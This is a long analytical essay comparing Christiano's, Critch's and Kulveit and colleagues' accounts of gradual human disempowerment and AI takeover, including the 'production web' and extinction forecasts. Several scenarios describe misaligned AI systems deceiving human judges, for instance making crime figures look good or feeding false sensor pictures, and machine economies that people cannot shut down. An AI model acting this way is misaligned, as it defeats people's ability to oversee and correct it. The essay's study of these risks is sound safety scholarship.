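Christiano guessed that the process would take between 3 and 30 years, depending on where one starts counting, and he set the story near the short end. He thought a slower version would be much less frightening, since people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that real societies would be so competent, because fraud and theft by AI might wreck a civilisation well before it built such elaborate defences. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about the same kind of risk, he again stressed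 that very few humans would understand the most important domains.

### Alignment or coordination?

Rivalry between states plays a large part in the second story. People could still shut down the factories during the boom, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. An agreement between the United States and China might have prevented the catastrophe, so one could reasonably call it a failure of coordination.

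Christiano mainly blames the machines. He told Critch, in a discussion of the story, that he considers all of them misaligned because they do things they can easily tell their users would not want. For example, nobody who buys a security camera wants its manufacturer to leave a hole through which an attacker could feed it false pictures. Each machine tries to make the world look good to a human judge, and together they succeed, so the catastrophe is not a case of machines trying to help people and getting in one another's way.

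One way to test his view is to imagine the same rivalry with intent-aligned machines. The watchdogs would then explain the danger honestly and suggest policies to avoid it. Governments would know why they needed a treaty and what it had to contain, which the people in the story never learn. They might still fail to sign one, as governments often have despite clear warnings. But their own sensors would no longer mislead them, so Christiano's ending could not happen as written. This supports his diagnosis of the story, but it doesn't show that intent alignment would prevent every gradual loss of control, and he did not think it would remove every existential risk from AI.

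### Likeness to the 2025 paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also describes a decline that people may not recognise while it is happening. The economy grows quickly, and its apparent prosperity hides the loss of human influence. Public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and tell them what the law is. Companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to use more AI, so the decline doesn't require a deliberate scheme or a grab for power by AI systems.

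In Christiano's story, crime figures improve because the police have learned to hide crime. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an AI-run state that could actually prevent crime and keep people very safe. The same powers let it stop protests before they begin, and it no longer needs its citizens' taxes or their service as soldiers and police. These citizens lose influence even though the crime figures are accurate, so the better measurement that would help in Christiano's story would not help them.

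This difference follows from what each side thinks has gone wrong. Christiano blames the way developers train AI systems and sees intent alignment as the solution. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough, because they think the fault lies in institutions that no longer need people.

The two accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Christiano's machines also follow their specification, which is to make things look good. His slow story also resembles one of the 2025 paper's six core claims, that where an institution already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. His account lacks the idea that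 institutions serve people because they depend on them.

### A separate source

The 2019 essay mentions neither Critch nor ARCHES, which did not yet exist. The 2021 story doesn't mention ARCHES either, but it does mention Critch, whose essay on multipolar failure had just appeared. Christiano says that Critch's essay reminded him to publish a story he had written a few months earlier, and that the two are similar in many ways. Critch's essay was therefore probably not the source of the story. But Christiano could have read ARCHES before writing the draft, and he and Critch had certainly talked, so the story is unlikely to be completely independent of Critch's work. Christiano himself attributes the story more broadly to a community of people who had been refining such stories together.

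The slow story also has older roots. In a review of *What failure looks like*, Zack Davis called it a dark mirror of Christiano's 2013 essay "Why Might the Future Be Good?", which asked how far an economy would stay humane as it took off. Another reviewer wished that Christiano had linked to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano's 2019 essay, so it had a source on gradual loss of control that was independent of ARCHES. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first-named author, had also commented on both of the essay's stories. LessWrong's date labels put his comment within about a year of the essay, before ARCHES came out. He gave two reasons for careful optimism: measurable goals might capture more of what people value than Christiano feared, and influence-seeking might take so much computation that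 developers could discourage it by penalising heavy computation. He did not know whether either would hold as systems grew. The comment is better evidence than a citation that Kulveit knew Christiano's argument in detail, but it does not mention human labour or what institutions would do without that labour.

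## Critch's production web, from 2020 to 2024

ARCHES gives about one page to the danger that machines push people out of the economy. Between 2020 and 2024, Critch built on that page in four texts, none of them written with Krueger. He turned a chain of possibilities into a story, explained why no single company or government in it could change the outcome, and finally estimated its probability.

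### Which research would help

The earliest of the four, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), appeared five months after ARCHES and contains no story. In it, Critch advised researchers on which fields to join. He wrote that he had formed his views mostly during the two years he spent on ARCHES, so the essay's debt to ARCHES is explicit. ARCHES proposed 29 research directions, whereas the essay covers ten areas in which people were already publishing. Critch scored each area out of ten and called the scores "entirely subjective".

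| Area | What researchers try to do | People / AI systems | Help to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Make AI cope with conditions unlike those of its training | Zero/single | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Define agents and decisions and prove theorems about them | Zero/single | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems together by trial and error | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 |
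| Preference learning | Infer what people want, so that AI can act on it | Single/single | 1 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Keep AI from doing damage on the way to its goal | Single/single | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Make the reasoning of AI understandable to people | Single/single | 8 | 6 |
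| Fairness | Keep automated decisions from treating people unfairly | Multi/single | 6 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Combine individual views into group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 |

The third column uses the delegation labels from ARCHES. Zero is an addition, for research with no person in the picture.

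Critch listed the areas in order of social complexity and thought that, roughly, the later ones dealt with more important and more neglected problems. His average scores for helpfulness rise in that order, from 2 for the areas without people to 4.75 for those with one person and 7 for those with several, but his averages for neglect in 2020 are 5, 4 and 5. Interpretability is an exception to the rise in helpfulness, since it concerns a single system but ties for the top score. Critch valued it partly because institutions that cannot see inside one another's AI may find it hard to cooperate or to regulate what the AI does.

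Critch gave the lowest score to preference learning, which is central to much work on alignment. He expected companies to use it mainly to model customers well enough to sell them things. He also thought that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree treaties about them. He said about half his motive for writing was the worry that research on one person and one system would not be enough.

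Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored almost as badly, although it deals with many systems at once. Critch thought companies would use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Teaching them to cooperate might prevent destructive conflicts, but it might also leave humans "gradually disenfranchised and perhaps replaced entirely" by better cooperators. ARCHES makes the same point in its warning about "runaway economies", but here Critch adds the word "gradually", which became more important later.

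A calculation in the essay shows why Critch worried about numbers. Suppose AI systems carry out some operation a million times, and each time the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $p$. To be just 55% sure that every operation is safe, society needs

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000}=0.55,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.9999994$$

or fewer than one failure in 1.6 million. The formula treats the operations as independent. Copies of one program share their faults, so a million runs of it are less like a million separate gambles than the formula implies, though a shared fault could also strike everywhere at once.

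He then sketched an "alignment revolution", in which companies learn to build powerful AI that obeys individual customers, and economic, social and political pressure makes them sell it instead of keeping it to themselves. The technology spreads widely, and society becomes too complicated for people to follow. They can no longer hold the world economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive, and they need algorithms to supervise the algorithms. This extends the multiplicity thesis from ARCHES by adding a loss of understanding that starts after alignment has succeeded.

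Critch's remedy was for computer scientists to prepare for rules that the public had not yet demanded. Companies can plausibly say that a law requiring AI audits is impossible to obey if the technique for auditing is ten years away, but less plausibly if researchers have already published it. This is a more political account of technical research than ARCHES offers.

The essay also uses a broader definition than ARCHES, which concerns only human extinction. Critch now included any risk of comparable moral weight. That could cover a future in which people survive without any power, though he did not give that example.

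### The story

On LessWrong on 31 March 2021, Critch, a mathematician who had once traded stocks by algorithm, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He introduced it as the sequel to the November essay, which had stressed the value of thinking about many people and many systems "but without concrete extinction scenarios". He supplied several scenarios, and most of them are versions of the production web. The basic version goes like this:

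1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Rival technology firms use it in "management assistants", which study a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff without them.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over the work of managers, sometimes even chief executives. Companies that hold back fall behind.
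3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade among themselves. Suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities join "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can carry on without input from anyone else. This is the production web.
4. One of the companies develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years most companies in the web have no human workers left. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.
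5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. People have no case in court either, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting wonderful goods for very little money.
6. Even the companies' own board members cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them content.
7. People eventually become certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended, and essential to daily life.
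8. The companies no longer need to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until humans cannot live.

The 2021 story has the same outline as the displacement scenario in ARCHES, but it explains why governments and courts fail to stop the machine economy, which ARCHES does not. Regulators cannot see what is happening, and courts cannot find a victim. In another version, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them. Neither version explains how construction firms and utilities came to have defences that an army could not overcome.

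The later version begins with managers who buy a tool that is useful at work, then find that it can do their jobs. It has no idealistic founders like those in ARCHES, and nobody sets out to create a company without people.

### Why changing one agent does not change the ending

Critch told the story more than once to make a theoretical point. He defined a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) as one that tends to happen no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people take turns at the front, so it does not matter much who leads. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

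*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes two slow variants of the production web that have the same ending but different actors. In one, engineers automate their own work before managers automate theirs. In the other, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

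Critch attributes all three endings to competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a *control loop*. A thermostat is one example, since it turns up the heating when an open window cools the room. In the market version, a company that keeps its staff charges higher prices and loses customers to a rival. Replacing its chief executive, or giving it software that cares about people, changes one seller among many, and the customers can still leave. An intervention aimed at the process would have to weaken the pressure itself, for instance through an agreement that binds all the sellers. Critch calls this a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result.

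He considered two natural remedies valuable and "arguably necessary". One was to work on individual systems, making every agent strongly averse to pushing humans aside. The other was to reduce competition to a tolerable level. The main dispute about the essay became what would happen if every automated company really did serve its owners.

The three variants are weaker evidence than they appear, because Critch wrote them all and kept the competitive pressure the same in each. Their common ending shows that he could imagine several routes to it, not that real markets would take any of them. The group in his restaurant analogy stays together because its members want to eat together, and they can change their minds at any corner. Firms that lose money for every month they delay would find it much harder to change course, so the analogy makes the process look gentler than his argument requires.

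Critch credits Thomas Krendl Gilbert with comments, interdisciplinary feedback and "input on the RAAP concept", but does not say which part Gilbert contributed. The essay links RAAPs to the sociological idea of a *field*, a social arena whose surroundings explain how people in it behave. Critch says he had learned of this idea only recently, and Gilbert may have told him about it. Either way, the concept that distinguishes the 2021 essay from ARCHES came partly from a conversation with someone who had not written ARCHES. The only other person Critch thanks for comments is Ramana Kumar.

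Some of these processes are fast. The second half of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with two countries whose monitoring systems trigger all-out retaliation against any apparent attack. The process here is each country threatening the other to deter its threats. In the story, one system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether a machine launches the weapons or a human does so in response to its warning.

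In a fast version of the production web, a fictional company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to create organisations that run themselves. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses for people, operate news sites that spread favourable stories about themselves, and arrange the abolition of nuclear weapons. Then they start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days. The story resembles a gradual decline only in that people are pleased with what is happening for most of it.

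### The story in a taxonomy

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written an earlier technical paper with Critch, had described humanity and its machines as if they were one human and one machine. By June 2023 he no longer thought this sufficient. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sets out an "exhaustive taxonomy" of the harms that AI could do to a whole society, arranged by who is accountable. The production web is the second story under Type 1, "Diffusion of responsibility", which covers technology for which no single group is primarily accountable.

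Before the production web, Critch and Russell tell a smaller story in which employers and police use a free program that predicts whether someone is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, so some of them steal, and their arrests confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell describe the victims as economically and legally disempowered, claim that it is possible "for *all of humanity* to become similarly disempowered", and use the production web to illustrate this. This wording is much closer to the language of the 2025 paper than anything in the displacement scenario of ARCHES.

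They also changed the story. In the new version, life gets better in almost every country before it gets worse. Some companies insist on keeping human workers out of idealism, and their competitors undercut them. They dropped the digital currencies and the point about consumer law, and added freight firms to the web. The most important change is a turning point that the characters can hardly perceive, because the change is too gradual for people to organise against it.

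The companies' goals also changed, from, loosely, maximising production in 2021 to a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status in 2023, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. These are ordinary commercial ambitions, so the later version relies less on software acquiring a strange aim during training. But the objectives are still hidden in networks that nobody can read, and Critch and Russell still call them "misaligned" with long-term human well-being.

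The ending is also less certain. People must decide when and how to shut the web down by force. In the best case they succeed, then endure decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Otherwise they either go to war with the companies or die out before anyone organises a defence.

Critch and Russell use comparisons with oil, tobacco and ants to argue that people might plausibly fail to stop an industry they had built. Oil companies have interfered with the regulation meant to restrain them. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. These comparisons make dependence easier to imagine, but the oil industry has always needed people to buy its products, and a production web by definition does not.

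Their proposals are more institutional than those in ARCHES. They want regulators to test algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration tests food and drugs. They also want a body to monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" for self-contained production webs and to assess whether humanity can still shut that economy down.

The paper does not cite ARCHES. It includes a 2019 paper that Krueger co-wrote, but neither ARCHES nor the 2021 essay is in its list of references. Yet the two taxonomies have almost the same skeleton. Both sort dangers by putting a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology:

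| What is true of the makers | ARCHES (2020) | TASRA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| No single group is responsible | 1a, uncoordinated development | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| They did not foresee how large the effect would be | 1b, unrecognised prepotence | Type 2, "bigger than expected" |
| They did not foresee that it would be harmful | 1c, unrecognised misalignment | Type 3, "worse than expected" |
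| They did not mean to release it | 1d, involuntary deployment | No type of its own; a laboratory leak is an example under Type 2 |
| They knew the danger and went ahead | 1e, voluntary deployment | Types 4 to 6, wilful indifference and weaponisation by criminals or states |

Critch and Russell also share with ARCHES its delegation labels, the 2010 flash crash, Turing's lecture on heretical machinery, and the proposal to disguise code so that nobody can remove its safeguards. Some of these were widely known, but it would be hard to explain why all of them appear together without ARCHES, which Critch co-wrote. Their paper therefore shows that a text can descend closely from ARCHES without citing it.

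### Industrial dehumanization

In October 2024 Critch explained on LessWrong why he was spending most of his time on a company that helps patients collect their medical records and prepare for appointments. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI, and most of his explanation is about the outcomes in which it does not survive.

He expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems able to do all kinds of human work, very soon. He put the chance of its arrival in 2025 at 20%, and the chance of its arrival before the end of 2029 at 80%. Extinction could then come in two ways:

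- Humanity loses control of one of the first such systems, with a probability of 35%. Most of this (28 percentage points) fell before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
- Humanity keeps control at first, then gradually gives up the Earth to machines, with a further probability of 50%. Most of this (40 points) fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Critch called the second path *extinction by industrial dehumanization*. Automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people, and pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict drives humanity extinct. The two figures can be added because he counted any loss of control over early AGI under the first path, even if automated industries did the killing afterwards. He did not spell it out, but the figures imply that if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, its chance of later dying out through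 dehumanization is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

These are one forecaster's judgements from 2024. He based them on years of study and private forecasting practice, and published no model from which anyone else could derive them.

The economic story is still the production web, and Critch reprinted the 2021 diagram of industries, but he gave a new explanation of why people allow it. In the 2021 and 2023 versions, competition brought about an outcome that nobody wanted. Now Critch expected between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate it willingly. He called their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within living people's lifetimes. Based on talks with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already held such views. In the terms of ARCHES, part of the danger had moved from uncoordinated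 development towards voluntary deployment.

This makes obedient AI less reassuring, since it can serve owners who do not care whether other people survive. It also weakens the claim that the process does not depend on particular agents, because successionists are particular agents with a particular belief. The estimate of their number is shaky too, because people who talk to Critch about extinction are not a random sample of AI developers, who are not a random sample of humanity. It is also unclear how such a minority would prevail when most money and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose dying out. Critch answered that the minority would gain power as industries dehumanized, until machines replaced the minority as well.

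In 2024 Critch proposed preserving industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries profit only while there are living humans, so they would lobby for laws that keep humans alive. Critch called this regulatory capture by humanity. ARCHES had already proposed keeping people economically relevant, but its research directions were about finding jobs in which a machine could not profitably replace a person. The 2024 proposal relied more on people as customers, and more on business than on mathematics.

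Customers need money, though, and a society that machines have put out of work may have little to spend on doctors. When asked how humans could maintain such a capture without economic, political or military power, Critch said they could not. He thought they would have to keep some of that power all along, and put the chance that they would at about 15%.

He held to the forecast the following month in a podcast debate with Liron Shapira. The show notes for Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) give his probability of doom as 85% and list industrial dehumanization as his most likely scenario.

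### After "Gradual Disempowerment"

Six months after "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared, Critch published another taxonomy with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI might kill all or almost all humans. Its list of related work includes one neutral sentence on "Gradual Disempowerment", describing it as a discussion of how humanity might slowly lose control of politics, the economy or culture. Critch and Tsimerman do not say whether they agree with the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" or whether it resembles Critch's earlier work.

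Their story of unintentional extinction resembles the production web, but much more of it takes place outside business. Language models handle most business correspondence by 2026. Household robots follow, and people befriend them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots deserve moral rights, and many of the robots argue their side well. Some countries let AI systems stand for office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber humans as both consumers and voters. Landowners cover fields with solar panels because machines pay more than farmers do, and most of the remaining people starve.

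The earlier production web stories do not mention friendship, elections or legal rights. Adding them extends the story from the economy to culture and the state, and these are the same three areas that organise the 2025 paper. Critch and Tsimerman had read the paper by then, so it may have influenced Critch here, though its critics and admirers usually discuss borrowing in the other direction. But a story about robots in daily life would probably include friends and politicians even without that influence.

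The two works also define the danger differently. Critch and Tsimerman consider only futures in which people are killed, and leave out extinction through falling birth rates on the grounds that killing is more abrupt. Their taxonomy therefore excludes a comfortable humanity with no say over its future, which "Gradual Disempowerment" would count as a catastrophe.

### How much came from ARCHES

Critch acknowledged ARCHES most openly in 2020, when he said that his ratings came mostly from writing it. In 2021 he cited its Risk Type 2b by number, as a description of a "slippery slope toward automation-driven extinction". That is the displacement scenario, so there is a documented link between the production web and the page of ARCHES it develops. But he placed the citation in a list of about a dozen earlier works that took a similar view, and didn't say that his story had begun with ARCHES. When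 he named his earlier writing on industrial dehumanization in 2024, he mentioned the 2023 paper and the 2021 essay but not ARCHES.

Some of the vocabulary in *ARCHES* lasted longer than the rest. The delegation labels appear in 2020 and again in 2023. "Agent-agnostic" survives into 2021, but there it describes a social process and no longer the broad use of "AI system" in *ARCHES*. *Prepotence* disappeared faster. Critch's web page about *ARCHES* lists introducing that concept as one of his two goals in co-writing the report. Yet the essay he wrote less than a year later, about an economy that nobody could switch off, does not use the word, and neither does the 2023 paper. Since one of its inventors dropped the term so quickly while keeping the idea, its absence from another author's work is very weak evidence about whether that author had read *ARCHES*.

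Critch's concern with risks from many AI systems may predate ARCHES. In 2024 he dated it to around 2015 and 2016, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that these risks would be more neglected than risks from a single system because they were harder to turn into definite research problems. He was writing eight years later, but his work in between supports his account, since he studied programs that can read each other's code before he co-wrote ARCHES. The report and the essays could therefore both have grown out of his own earlier concern, with Krueger contributing to the report.

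The central image also has an older public source. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* lists a 2016 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on the "ascended economy", a closed network of companies that operate without humans and gradually stop respecting human values. The post contains most of the displacement scenario, four years before ARCHES. Anyone writing about such an economy in 2025 could have taken it directly from Alexander, so the scenario is weaker evidence of descent than it seemed from the report's own citations.

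## The 2025 argument compared with its predecessors

Critch's production web scenario begins with managers at ordinary companies adopting useful software and ends with companies that no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why companies, governments and customs serve people as well as they do today.

### The six claims

They use the word *alignment* more broadly than most AI researchers. For them it is the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and the system may be a chatbot, a market or a government. Their argument consists of six claims:

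1. Large social systems such as economies and governments respond to what people do, and on the whole they produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
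4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make another worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. They may not even be able to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

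*Position*, the version that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, states the fourth claim more bluntly: AI may amplify existing misalignment.

Most of the argument depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need human labour and cooperation. If votes, laws and conscience were the only reasons institutions served people, automation would be much less of a threat. "Gradual Disempowerment" admits that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes implicit alignment hard to test.

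### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their account of the economy with coffee. People can try to steer the industry explicitly, as when a customer refuses a brand that mistreats farmers or baristas go on strike. But the customer gets her coffee mainly because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, whether or not they care about her. She can pay them mainly because somebody pays her to work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Human effort and human wants therefore drive most of the economy.

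AI could weaken both kinds of alignment. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott achieves little if the participants have hardly any money. Households without wages also stop being the customers companies most need to please. Unless governments or investments replace the lost income, companies will produce for the people or other entities that still have money to spend.

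Companies have several reasons to replace workers with AI. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must obey safety rules, but so far they face few such burdens when they use AI. Firms can copy a trained AI system, whereas every new surgeon needs years of education. Students have little reason to spend those years preparing for a profession that AI may soon take over, so human skills may decline before AI is ready to replace them. "Gradual Disempowerment" also sketches a model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising pay in the early years would not show that workers were safe.

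Culture needs more explanation because customs involve neither wages nor elections. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and stories as things that spread from person to person and compete to survive. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it. A destructive ideology may spread too, but a community that it ruins cannot pass it on, which roughly limits how harmful a culture can become. People also steer culture deliberately through teaching, criticism and choices about what to publish. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of it, an idea could spread without benefiting its human audience, or without having one.

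"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting brought out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. So a pattern of behaviour can pass from one machine to another. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and a culture independent of humans would have to spread without their interest.

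Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, so he cannot treat them or their families too badly. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that these needs helped bring about public education and wider political rights, and that they may influence governments more than elections do. AI could provide revenue, surveillance and armed force with very few people. It could also weaken elections, because laws that machines draft and interpret may become too complicated for voters to judge.

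### A state that lives on AI profits

A *rentier state* is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and therefore depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that implicit alignment can weaken without AI. An example with invented figures shows how a state that taxes AI could come to resemble a rentier state.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If half of those people stopped working for a year and had nothing to spend, the government would lose $40 billion, so it has a strong reason to give them some of what they want. It also has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since educated and healthy workers pay more tax.

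AI then takes over most work. The government taxes the profits of AI companies and now collects $300 billion, only $15 billion of it from people. The same strike would cost the government $7.5 billion, or 2.5% of its revenue. Spending on schools brings in almost no extra revenue, but spending on power stations and data centres brings in a great deal.

People have lost most of their wages, so the government gives them an income funded by new taxes. They may live better than before, but the government can now cut off that income, and they can do little to affect government revenue. In existing rentier states, rulers can use their revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics.

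The comparison with oil could exaggerate the danger or understate it. Norway has earned a large part of its public revenue from oil for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's reduced need for taxes. But Norway also taxes wages and needs Norwegian workers, so it does not test the whole argument. The comparison could understate the danger because existing rentier states still need people to work as police and officials, and a state that automated those jobs might not.

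### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use *relative disempowerment* for cases where people lose influence over a system but still live well, perhaps better than ever. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

A falling share of income can leave people unable to afford food, even if their income grows. Suppose people start with all the income in the economy, and their income then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 2%. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but AI-run businesses can outspend them 49 to 1 on land and other things that are hard to make more of. If those businesses want the land, its price may rise until people cannot afford to grow food on it. This would not happen if people kept enough land and the courts protected their ownership, so the economic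 danger depends partly on what happens to the state.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses many Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate art and share knowledge widely, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might similarly flourish on the margins of a much larger machine culture. In the extreme case of absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, or AI systems would use them as a resource in ideological battles. In politics, relative disempowerment would mean a safe, efficient country whose citizens cannot change its course, and absolute disempowerment would mean a state that treats its citizens as a threat.

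### Why the systems may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that relying on voters to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain governments, would be enough.

Whoever gains power in one system can use it in the others for any purpose. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. The example is mixed, because many governments eventually restricted smoking under pressure from doctors and campaigners. But those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers, and the argument is about governments that don't need them.

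Repairing one system can also create too much reliance on another. Redistributing AI profits protects people's incomes, but as the tax example shows, it makes them dependent on a state that needs them less. A government that regulates AI-made culture gains power over what its citizens read and think. Giving voters more power over the government would help limit this, but would also make the government more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

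The same incentives also act on every system at once. AI companies have reason to oppose some kinds of regulation, governments compete to develop AI, and some people are trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI. Humanity could lose influence as a result, even if none of them wants that.

These arguments show how checks and balances could fail, but not how often they would. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls the risk substantial without giving a probability, whereas in 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization.

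### Claim by claim

In this table, Christiano's column covers his 2019 essay and his 2021 story and interview. Critch's column covers his work from 2020 to 2024, except ARCHES.

| Claim | ARCHES | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure to automate | Autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions | Countries that slow down fall behind | Drives every version of the production web | Pushes firms, states and individuals to rely on AI |
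| No single responsible agent | Yes, as "uncoordinated development" | Partly: many separate systems, each misaligned | Yes, the central theme | Yes: people and institutions follow local incentives |
| Aligning individual systems is not enough | Yes, because many people will use many systems | Not his argument: his stories describe a failure to align them | Yes, because competition between their owners remains | Yes, because society can drift while each system does as instructed |
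| Institutions serve people because they need them | Only as trade leverage over companies | Absent | For companies, which need workers and customers | Central, for economy, culture and state |
| Culture as a system that can drift | Brief remarks on trust and belief | Machines manipulate people | Machines spread favourable news; some people welcome being replaced | A full account of how ideas compete and spread |
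| States freed from citizens | Absent | Leaders lose control of automated armies and offices | Governments fall behind, relax rules or fear civil war | Governments no longer need taxpayers, soldiers or human officials |
| Failures that spread between systems | Displacement and enfeeblement make fatal AI more likely | Companies capture regulators; one automated system's failure sets off others | Business success weakens courts, regulators and public opposition | Economy, culture and state can each misalign the others |
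| The final outcome | Extinction | People lose the ability to steer, probably followed by a takeover | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |

Competitive pressure appears in every column, but it is too common in writing about automation to show where the 2025 paper came from. The row on responsibility is a little more informative. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch wrote that one could blame his imagined catastrophe on competitive pressures that "gradually excluded humans from controlling the world" and later from existing. Apart from the extinction, this is close to a summary of the 2025 argument about the economy.

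Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had advised Critch on the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do. He wrote that one should ask whether a market has monopolies, unions and effective regulation. Kulveit and colleagues reason in much the same way but don't use Critch's term.

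### Would aligned machines be enough?

On intent alignment, Kulveit and colleagues are much closer to ARCHES and Critch than to Christiano, whose stories assume that people have failed to solve it.

In 2021, Christiano asked Critch why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain to the board where the company was heading. Critch replied that the board, afraid of losing to faster rivals, would already have told the AI to consult it less often. He thought every board would want the others to slow down, but none could arrange it. Christiano also thought that companies would lose very little efficiency by preserving human values. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected companies that ignored those values to win while AI was still spreading.

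The 2025 paper does not settle this dispute, but its argument about the state avoids part of it. In the tax example, every machine could do exactly what it was told. The AI companies earn their profits honestly, the tax office's software collects the right amount, and the welfare system pays everyone on time. People still lose leverage over the government because it no longer needs their money. However, they would suffer only if the government misused the freedom this gives it. Aligned AI might warn citizens in time to prevent that, provided that it worked for them and not only for the government.

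### From trade leverage to implicit alignment

The central idea of "Gradual Disempowerment" is that institutions serve people because institutions need them. This claim is the best test of how far the paper descends from earlier writing, since it is central to the paper and Christiano does not make it. On AXRP, he compared a world that has delegated its work to AI with one that has taken on 100 billion new employees. In his comparison, people lose control to a workforce too strong for them to dismiss. "Gradual Disempowerment" adds that people lose influence because nobody needs them to work.

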